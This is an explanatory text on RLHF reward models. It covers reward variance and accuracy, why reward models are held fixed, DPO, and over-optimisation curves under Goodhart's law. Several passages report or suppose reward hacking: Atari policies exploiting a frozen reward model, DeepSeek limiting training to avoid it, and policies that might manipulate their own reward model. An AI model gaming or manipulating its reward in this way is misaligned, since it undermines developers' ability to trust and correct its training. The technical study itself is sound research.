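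A higher score on RewardBench 2 does not always mean that a reward model will train a better policy. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy on 17 reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised the policy's average on nine tests from 54.1 to around 60. Some with high scores barely helped, and these had started from a different base model than the policy or been trained on different prompts. In *PoEM*, policies trained on two smaller Skywork reward models, which score about 75 on RewardBench 2, also earned reward from the model that scores 84.1, although all three reward models were trained on the same preference data.

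### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. PPO and similar algorithms, known as policy gradient methods, make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average for that prompt. In a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each answer (its logit, which determines its probability), the logit changes at the rate

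probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

The speed of learning therefore depends on the gaps between scores, whereas accuracy depends only on their order. Reward variance measures those gaps. For a prompt x, it is

E[(r(x, y) − m(x))²]

where the policy writes the answer y and m(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

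Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, and people prefer A to B and B to C. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and uses the rest of its range for answers that the policy almost never gives. It ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.00007. A second reward model scores them 0.9, 0 and 0.3. It ranks one of the three pairs, B and C, in the wrong order, but its reward variance is 0.14. By the formula above, A's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.003 under the first reward model and 0.167 under the second, about 50 times as fast.

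Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10. The result holds for both the proxy reward and the gold reward. For the simplified policy, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily many times longer than training with one that misranks almost every pair but scores a single good answer far above the rest.

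Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise their variance, but it would also amplify the noise along with the signal in each update, because developers estimate the update's direction from a sample of answers. In preliminary experiments, it did not change the results.

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained five smaller reward models on preference pairs it had labeled. Across the five, the share of training pairs that came from the policy ranged from none to all. For a sixth reward model, they compressed the gold reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100%. They then put all the scores on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each reward model.

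The perfectly accurate reward model had a reward variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on pairs from an existing dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the negative one is partly due to the model that was built to be accurate and slow.

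In the experiment, accuracy also depended on where the answers came from. The reward model trained without any answers from the policy was right on 76% of pairs from the existing dataset but only 59% of pairs generated by the policy.

High variance does not make up for inaccuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward while moving less from the reference policy. Over longer runs, an inaccurate proxy is more likely to lead to over-optimisation. In best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, which fits the strong correlation Malik and colleagues found there.

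### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also weights every misranked pair equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of analysis to work out which errors affect a policy.

Some reward model errors have almost no effect on training. If the model scores an answer wrongly but still below the average for the policy's answers, training will usually make that answer less likely anyway. An error on an answer the policy hardly ever gives also makes little difference, because the answer's low probability scales down its effect on the update.

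An error in the reward model can even help the policy reach the best answer sooner. In one example, the best answer has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, a mediocre answer has a gold reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad answers with a gold reward of −1 share the remaining 45%. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. With the gold rewards, the average is 0, so the best answer's logit rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre answer's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and takes a long time to leave it. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best answer's logit then rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and every other logit falls, so the policy moves straight to the best answer.

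The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad answer, which can make the policy worse. A less obvious error, according to the analysis, is a middling score for a bad answer that the policy often gives. That score can keep the policy giving the same answer, even if the best answer still scores highest.

The proofs concern a simple policy that answers a single prompt, but similar stalling occurred in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When each constraint earned half the reward and one was much easier, the model could learn only the easy one. When only fully correct answers earned a reward, it learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

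Shang and colleagues then revised the measure of accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a misranked pair as an error if the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's average. A weighted version gives more weight to answers that the policy is likely to produce. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the weighting did not consistently help. Even so, the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy computed on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts predicted the gains even less well.

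The connection is weak, as four of the 13 reward models show. The accuracy columns are for the training prompts, and the harm-aware figures are for the Llama policy.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Gold reward gain, Llama-3.2-1B | Gold reward gain, OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.6% | 82.2% | +0.36 | +0.21 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64.8 | 86.4% | 88.8% | +0.38 | +0.24 |
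| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 39.0 | 82.8% | 85.0% | −1.95 | +0.28 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 77.8% | 86.4% | +0.40 | +0.28 |

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM's improved one policy the most but seriously damaged the other. Neither kind of accuracy predicted the damage. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score on RewardBench 2 but improved both policies more than the Skywork model did. The training runs made only two passes through the prompts, so they favour reward models that improve a policy quickly. As in Gao and colleagues' simulation, the gold reward was a neural network's score, not human judgement. The general pattern held when the researchers used the Skywork model as the gold reward, and when a GPT model judged the policies' answers.

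### What a reported accuracy supports

High accuracy on held-out human comparisons is evidence that a reward model predicts those raters' verdicts on answers like the ones they saw. Calling the model close to human judgement also requires knowing how often the raters agree with each other on the same pairs. Neither figure shows whether the raters judged well. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a policy with the raters whose labels trained its reward model shows only that training fitted the policy to those raters, and that a policy can score higher on such a test by exploiting quirks in how they label.

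A benchmark score is weaker evidence of how well a reward model will work in training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the model itself. To judge whether a reward model will work as a proxy, a developer should measure its accuracy and the variance of its rewards on answers from the policy it will train. These measurements go out of date as training changes the policy's answers.

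## Why is the reward model usually held fixed while the policy learns?

Training changes the policy's answers, so a reward model that was accurate at the start of a run may be less accurate by the end. Developers still usually keep it fixed until the run ends, partly because of how reinforcement learning works, which would matter on any budget, and partly because of the price of labels and the difficulty of running several training processes at once.

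### A target that stays put

Lambert explains in his textbook that in standard reinforcement learning, the reward is a static part of the environment that the designer cannot change. Freezing the reward model makes the reward static in RLHF too, and gives policy training a single best solution.

To derive that solution for one prompt, write r(y) for the score of answer y, and define a new distribution:

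π\*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all answers

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the score in the training objective, the terms containing ρ cancel:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy π now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

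With two answers, Z cancels as well, and the best odds of B against A are

(ρ(B) / ρ(A)) · e^((r(B) − r(A))/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and β is 0.25. The best policy's odds of giving B rather than A are 0.11 × e⁴, or about 6.1 to 1, so it gives B 86% of the time. If developers retrain the reward model halfway through the run and B's score falls to 0.5, those odds fall to 0.11 × e², or about 0.82 to 1, and the best policy gives B only 45% of the time. A policy that had already reached 86% would then have to undo more than half of its increase from 10%.

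Policies also take a long time to reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO with the formula for the optimal policy on a task where they knew the reward exactly. After 2 million answers, the length of their main runs, the policy was still well short of the best possible reward, and longer training closed most of the gap. If the reward model changes often, the policy may never get near the optimum for any version of it.

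However, the policy should give up a gain if B's new score is more accurate than the old one. Freezing the reward model ensures only that training has a fixed target, and the policy that reaches it may be bad.

Even when the reward model is frozen, π\* can change because it also depends on the reference policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes a training stage in which the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Doing this in the example after the policy had reached 86% would raise the optimal odds of B from 6.1:1 to about 331:1, although neither score had changed. Developers can evidently train successfully while the optimum moves, at least when it moves at intervals they choose.

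### Outdated value estimates

PPO normally trains another network, the critic, to predict the score the policy's answer will receive. The algorithm makes an answer more likely if it scores above the prediction. If the reward model changes, the critic's predictions still reflect the old scores.

Suppose that for one prompt the policy gives responses A and B equally often, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The critic learns to predict 0.5, so A scores 0.5 below the prediction and B scores 0.5 above it. A retrained reward model might score them 2 and 3, which expresses the same preference. Until the critic adjusts, A scores 1.5 above the prediction and B 2.5 above, so whenever the policy produces A, the update makes A more likely. These errors cancel over many samples, but they add noise to each batch.

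The problem is worse for methods such as Q-learning, which choose actions by comparing learned value estimates, because an outdated estimate leads directly to a wrong choice. Christiano and colleagues' reward model changed throughout training, so they preferred policy gradient methods, which work better with a changing reward. For their simulated robots, they also adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied behaviour. Without enough variety, a policy may stop trying an action before the reward model learns to score it highly.

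A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. In *DeepSeek-R1*'s version, the policy generates 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Since the same reward model scores the whole group, there is no old prediction to correct. Outdated value estimates are therefore a problem only for some algorithms, whereas the moving optimum affects every algorithm that maximises this objective.

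### Slow and costly labels

Ziegler and colleagues would have needed 500,000 labels instead of 60,000 if raters had judged all 2 million answers in one of their summarisation runs, four at a time. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about 1 dollar or more, and sometimes above 10 dollars. At 1 to 10 dollars each, 60,000 labels would cost 60,000 to 600,000 dollars, and 500,000 labels would cost 500,000 to 5 million dollars.

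The timing of labels matters as much as their price. In the version that retrained the reward model during the run, Ziegler and colleagues scheduled how many labels they needed before each stage of policy training. Apart from the initial batch, three quarters of the labels were due by the halfway point. If the raters fell behind, policy training paused. To avoid gaps, the system always kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for raters.

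Developers who rely on commercial suppliers for preference data cannot update a reward model with fresh human judgements every hour, even with unlimited computing power. According to Lambert, a typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers may have to throw out much of the early data. Buyers also need to book specialists in areas such as mathematics weeks ahead.

Some feedback is faster to collect. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed only a few seconds per comparison, which made updating the reward model during training practical in 2017. Lambert points out that chatbots can ask their users to choose between two answers, and that an AI judge's preference costs less than a cent. At that price, the 500,000 comparisons would cost under 5,000 dollars, but the reward model would then learn the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

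Even when labels are cheap, there are other reasons not to retrain a reward model. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1 on 66,000 pairs, each judged four times by its DeepSeek-V3 model. Even several hundred thousand such judgements would cost only a few thousand dollars at Lambert's price. Yet the team limited how long the policy trained on preference-based rewards, and the reasons it gave against retraining reward models were computing and complexity, not labels.

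### Updates without new judgements

Developers could keep changing the reward model without asking anyone anything, but this would add no information about what people prefer. Suppose the reward model gives A a score 1.5 higher than B's, and so an 82% chance of winning. If developers let the reward model label the pair itself and always record A as the winner, the loss pushes the gap wider, with a strength of 0.18. After many repetitions the reward model is nearly certain that people prefer A, but no person has said so. If developers instead record A as the winner at random 82% of the time, the pushes in the two directions average out to zero:

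0.82 × 0.18 − 0.18 × 0.82 = 0

The same limit applies to more elaborate schemes. A reward model depends on the stored comparisons, the pretrained network it started from and the training procedure. Further processing can extract evidence already in these sources, but it cannot add evidence about a preference that none of them reflects.

It can still be worth getting more out of existing evidence, for example by retraining the reward model from a better pretrained network or giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current answers. An AI judge with written instructions also adds information, though that information comes from the judge's training and from whoever wrote the instructions.

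New data also have to cover the cases where the scores are wrong. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) describes an experiment in which driving policies learn from manoeuvres picked by a critic, a network that serves as the reward model. The critic was unreliable in Boston, which was not one of its training cities. The researchers updated it during training, but in their control runs its rank correlation with the true driving score in Boston was 0.13 to 0.44, lower than before training began.

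This is an argument against updating a reward model without new evidence. It also means that updates can be useful only as often as new evidence arrives. Once raters have judged the policy's latest answers, the argument gives no reason to keep the old reward model.

### Scores on different scales

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so if a policy scores 1.2 under one reward model and 0.9 under another, it has not necessarily got worse. The gaps between answers' scores also depend partly on when the reward model's training stopped, so two models trained on similar data can rank answers similarly but differ in how far apart they score them.

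The spread of the scores also affects training. In the formula for the best policy, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier example, a retrained reward model that gave the answers scores of 0 and 2 would raise the best policy's odds of choosing B from 6.1:1 to 331:1. Developers who retrain the reward model can therefore weaken the KL penalty without intending to.

With a frozen reward model, developers can plot the average score over a run and save the checkpoint, or stored copy of the policy, that scores highest. If the reward model changes along the way, one part of the curve is no longer comparable with the next. But there are simple remedies:

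- **Rescoring:** developers can store each checkpoint's answers and score them all again with one reward model.
- **Standardising:** Ziegler and colleagues rescaled each new reward model so that the reference policy's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 2 then always meant two standard deviations above the reference policy's average.
- **Comparing policies directly:** the same team had raters compare answers from the current policy with answers from the reference policy throughout training. The share of wins does not depend on any reward model.

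GRPO removes the difference in scale from the policy update by subtracting the group's average from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four answers, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 10, 14, 18 and 22.

Standardising scores cannot make two reward models rank answers the same way. If a retrained reward model ranks the policy's new answers differently, developers still have to find out which ranking is right. Freezing the reward model avoids this disagreement only because there is no second ranking to compare, so a steadily rising reward curve is weak evidence that people would like the later answers more.

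### Memory, debugging and repeat runs

PPO needs four large networks: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) classifies the reward model and the reference policy as frozen, and the policy and the critic as trainable. A frozen reward model only reads each finished answer once and outputs a score, so developers can easily move it to separate machines.

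Training the reward model alongside the policy would take much more memory. Training stores a gradient for each parameter, and the common optimiser Adam adds two running averages, so each parameter requires four numbers instead of one. At two bytes per number, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the size used for InstructGPT, would need 48 gigabytes instead of 12, plus space for the intermediate results that training also stores. Developers can avoid most of this by pausing the policy's training while they retrain the reward model. Freezing the reward model also doesn't speed up the slowest part of the process, which according to Besta and colleagues is generating answers one token at a time.

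Ziegler and colleagues' system collected labels, trained the reward model and trained the policy all at once, and a bug in any of these broke the whole run. To find a fault, they often had to switch to working on one part separately and then switch back.

Bad labels were also harder to contain, because the reward model might already have trained on a careless rater's work by the time the labelling company identified that rater. The team also failed to notice that raters were rewarding summaries that simply copied sentences from the source, which it blamed partly on the difficulty of checking quality during a live run. One of the resulting policies copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles.

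A frozen reward model also makes experiments cheaper to repeat. Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, and a team can rerun training with the same reward model while paying only for computing. If people judge the policy's answers during the run, each repetition produces different answers that need new labels. Ziegler and colleagues could not rule out that one advantage they measured for collecting labels during training was mostly noise, because repeat runs with human raters cost too much.

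They concluded that the best compromise was to collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model only while the policy trained between them.

### What DeepSeek did instead

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code. They are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning the policy learns to score well without doing the task well. Retraining them also takes substantial computing resources and complicates the training process. Holding a reward model fixed therefore avoids the extra computation and complexity but leaves it open to exploitation. DeepSeek could use rule-based checks instead because the answers to these tasks can be verified.

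The team did use learned reward models for general requests, where no rule could check the answer. The final reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. Limiting how long the policy trains against a reward model is an alternative to updating the reward model.

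The published figures allow a rough check of the claim about computing. Training the helpfulness reward model took one pass over 66,000 pairs, or 132,000 answers. If the final stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 answers per step, the policy generated about 205,000 answers in the last 400 steps alone, and generating an answer takes much longer than processing one. Retraining the reward model once would therefore have been practical given the computing used for the whole run, but retraining it every few dozen steps would not.

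*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek no longer trains a separate network to output a score. Instead, the policy judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and its answering together. The judge changes throughout training, and no extra network takes up memory. DeepSeek reports that it needed only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model's reasoning extends them to new tasks. This approach overcomes the engineering objections, but far fewer human judgements now constrain the scores. The question of whether a policy could steer its own reward model also becomes more pressing.

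### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the rearranged formula above, r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. If raters preferred A to B, the loss is

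loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π(B)/ρ(B)))

Direct preference optimisation uses the reward model's usual loss, with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores. Minimising this loss makes the policy raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, compared with the reference policy. Developers can run it like ordinary supervised training. They can also compute the reference policy's probabilities once and store them, since the answers in the training data never change.

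Standard DPO is convenient because it trains on a fixed set of stored comparisons, often between answers written by earlier or different models. As a result, the policy gets no feedback on the new answers it has started to produce. With a frozen reward model, the policy still writes new answers during training and receives scores for them.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B 10% of the time each, and training lowers A to 5% and B to 0.5%. The loss improves because A is now ten times as likely as B. But the policy has moved 14.5 percentage points of probability to other answers, and the stored pair contains no information about how good those are. Lambert describes this effect, known as preference displacement, as one possible reason why DPO tends to do slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Many developers use DPO anyway because it is simple.

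One can also treat a DPO policy as a reward model by scoring answers with β log(π(y)/ρ(y)). In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared these scores with those of ordinary reward models, using language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two did about equally well on data like the training data, but on other datasets the ordinary reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the DPO scores were on average 3% less accurate. The team then trained a small policy for two further rounds on newly generated answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when the labels came from an ordinary reward model, and to 11.1% when they came from the DPO scores.

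Online versions of DPO generate new pairs of responses during training instead of relying on a fixed dataset. Developers then need human raters, an AI judge or a reward model again to compare the responses. If they use a model, they also have to decide how often to update it.

### If feedback were free

If accurate human judgements were instant and free, and computing cost nothing, the objections about labels, memory and repeat runs would disappear. Every update to the reward model would have new judgements to learn from. Developers would still need a common standard for comparing checkpoints, but they could keep one reward model fixed for that purpose and train the policy against another.

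A reward model that changes during training gives the policy a moving target. The policy learns in small steps, and each step helps only if the scores that guided it still roughly hold afterwards. This is the principled reason to hold the reward model fixed, but it supports keeping the scores stable only for long enough to learn from them. Developers could freeze the reward model for a whole run or a few hundred steps, or change it slowly throughout, although naive updates can make training unstable. The need for stable scores does not justify reusing an old reward model for the next run when raters have already judged the new policy's answers.

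## What goes wrong when a policy is trained hard against a frozen reward model?

Early in training, the policy's scores rise and people usually like its answers more too. If training goes on long enough, the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse. This is over-optimisation, and researchers treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning a high score, but the score no longer matches what people want.

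### High scores contain errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true value to people plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reference policy writes 100 answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The variances of value and error add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winning score, about 1.8, is true gain, and the rest is error.

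The reward model in this example has no bias, since its errors average zero over all answers. Selection creates the bias, because an answer is more likely to win if its error happens to be positive. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal distributions with means of zero:

expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the errors had four times the variance of the values, only a fifth of any rise in score would be real.

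Picking the best of n answers gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For 100 answers, the bound is about 3.6 nats. Reinforcement learning gives much the same result. At 3.6 nats, the ideal policy under a KL penalty would gain 3.8 in score and 1.9 in true value.

More optimisation would always improve the answers here, although their true value would rise only half as much as their score. The best of 10,000 answers would score 5.4 on average and have an average true value of 2.7. Gao and colleagues conclude that independent, normally distributed error cannot explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

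### Rare, large errors

Suppose instead that the reward model is exactly right about 99% of answers and gives a random 1% of them 20 points too many. On randomly chosen pairs it would still be about 99% accurate. With true values again drawn from a standard normal distribution, best-of-n selection gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that an overrated answer wins | Average true gain |
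|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.09 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.97 |

The true gain peaks at around 25 answers and then falls, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated answer that outscores every accurately scored one. If the overrated answers were also 2 points worse than average, picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers would give people a slightly worse answer than picking one at random.

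*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If that chance is 1/t², for example, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by about 20 at a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. It could gain the same 20 points by giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, at a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. A KL penalty does little to prevent either change, and neither improves true quality, because the overrated answers are no better than average.

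Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed error distribution, with arbitrarily high average scores and KL divergences arbitrarily close to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the ideal policy's answers without limit.

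To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. One scored random strings of tokens, and the other scored both random strings and text from Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of 13 nats.

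Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. The reassuring theorem also assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails for real reward models. Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but a policy can still gain from errors below the cap.

### Answers outside the data

In both examples, the errors in the answers' scores were random, but a trained network's errors follow a pattern because it applies what it learned from familiar answers to unfamiliar ones. For instance, a reward model that has learned to favour length may do no harm among answers of ordinary length. But as Gao and colleagues point out, it also favours longer answers well beyond the point where the extra length stops benefiting people.

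Each training step makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the reward model overrates. It also shifts the policy's distribution of answers towards features that the reward model associates with quality. The next step starts from this shifted distribution, where raters compared fewer answers and the scores are less reliable.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models trained on the same preference data differ in scoring unfamiliar answers. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each with five different seeds, making 25 reward models. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the tasks, when two reward models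 from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

The reward models disagreed more as the policy was trained. On a summarisation task, the researchers took answers from the policy every 2,000 steps and ranked them with each reward model. The average correlation between the rankings fell over training, and fell most when the KL penalty was weak. The policy had become tuned to one reward model's scores on kinds of answers for which the preference comparisons did not determine which reward model was right.

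Gao and colleagues give an example of this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, though the gold reward for that answer was much lower than for the sponge. Of 30,000, the top-scoring answer was a sentence about potholes. The gold reward in such simulations is also a network's score, and it was slightly higher for the pothole answer than for the sponge.

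### Early experiments with frozen rewards

The first tests used video games and simulated robots, where the game's score or the robot task's built-in reward shows whether a policy has really improved. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they gathered all feedback at the start. In the table tennis game Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing and few of winning. The labels came from the game's score, so careless raters did not cause the problem.

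The frozen reward model in that experiment had been trained only on poor play. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether one also trained on good play would do better. They trained policies on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, collected throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

A new policy trained against a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any of nine Atari games than policies trained alongside a changing reward model, although having a complete reward model from the first step might be expected to speed up learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

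The reward model had already guided one policy to success, but it had learned from comparisons of clips recorded as that policy trained. A new policy starting from scratch takes a different path through training. In the original runs, new comparisons could correct a loophole once the policy began to exploit it. The score sometimes dropped for a while in those runs too, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

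McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on this kind of retraining in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. They varied how long the first policy trained between batches of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each. When the first policy trained longer between batches, it ran better, but new policies trained on its reward model ran worse.

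A likely explanation is the mix of clips that were compared. A first policy trained for 8 million steps soon ran well, so nearly all its clips showed good running. A policy trained for 1 million steps produced clips ranging from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the longer runs had learned little about the stages between falling over and running that a new policy must pass through. The effect did not appear in their simpler grid environments, and they caution that failures in Atari games may have other causes.

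For language models, these results apply most directly to reusing reward models. A reward model that worked well in one training run may fail with another policy, even on the same task.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues used their simulated rater to measure how the gold reward changes as optimisation continues. They optimised against the proxy reward in two ways, with best-of-n selection and with PPO, and in most of their PPO runs they left out the KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

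best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and the gain there is β · d.

These examples use invented values for α and β. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls to zero by 25 nats. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at about 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 nats and raises the gain to 3.1, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training.

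The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). However, the formulas were fitted to data, not derived from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start, which cannot be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

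Larger reward models gave higher and later peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while β fell smoothly. Gao and colleagues link the α term to the kind of error in the first worked example, which wastes part of every gain, and the β term mainly to failures on unfamiliar answers. If they are right, a larger reward model judges unfamiliar answers better.

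More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all improved, the larger ones generally faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not.

Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy gained less from training because it started from a better position. The study compared only these two sizes, and the researchers warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

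PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so KL divergence is not a common scale for comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward, where PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Later tests of the curves

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, which train directly on stored comparisons, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, and this is the shape of the best-of-n formula. The results support a rise and fall in win rate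 as d increases, but they provide little evidence about which of the two formulas is correct.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of these data. They then found the peak gold reward for each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

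The peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.5 to 3.6, and an equal further gain on this curve would take more than a billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy without label noise, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peaks. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0%, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

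The researchers derived their formula from a model much like the first worked example, with normally distributed true values. In that model, the gain from any policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

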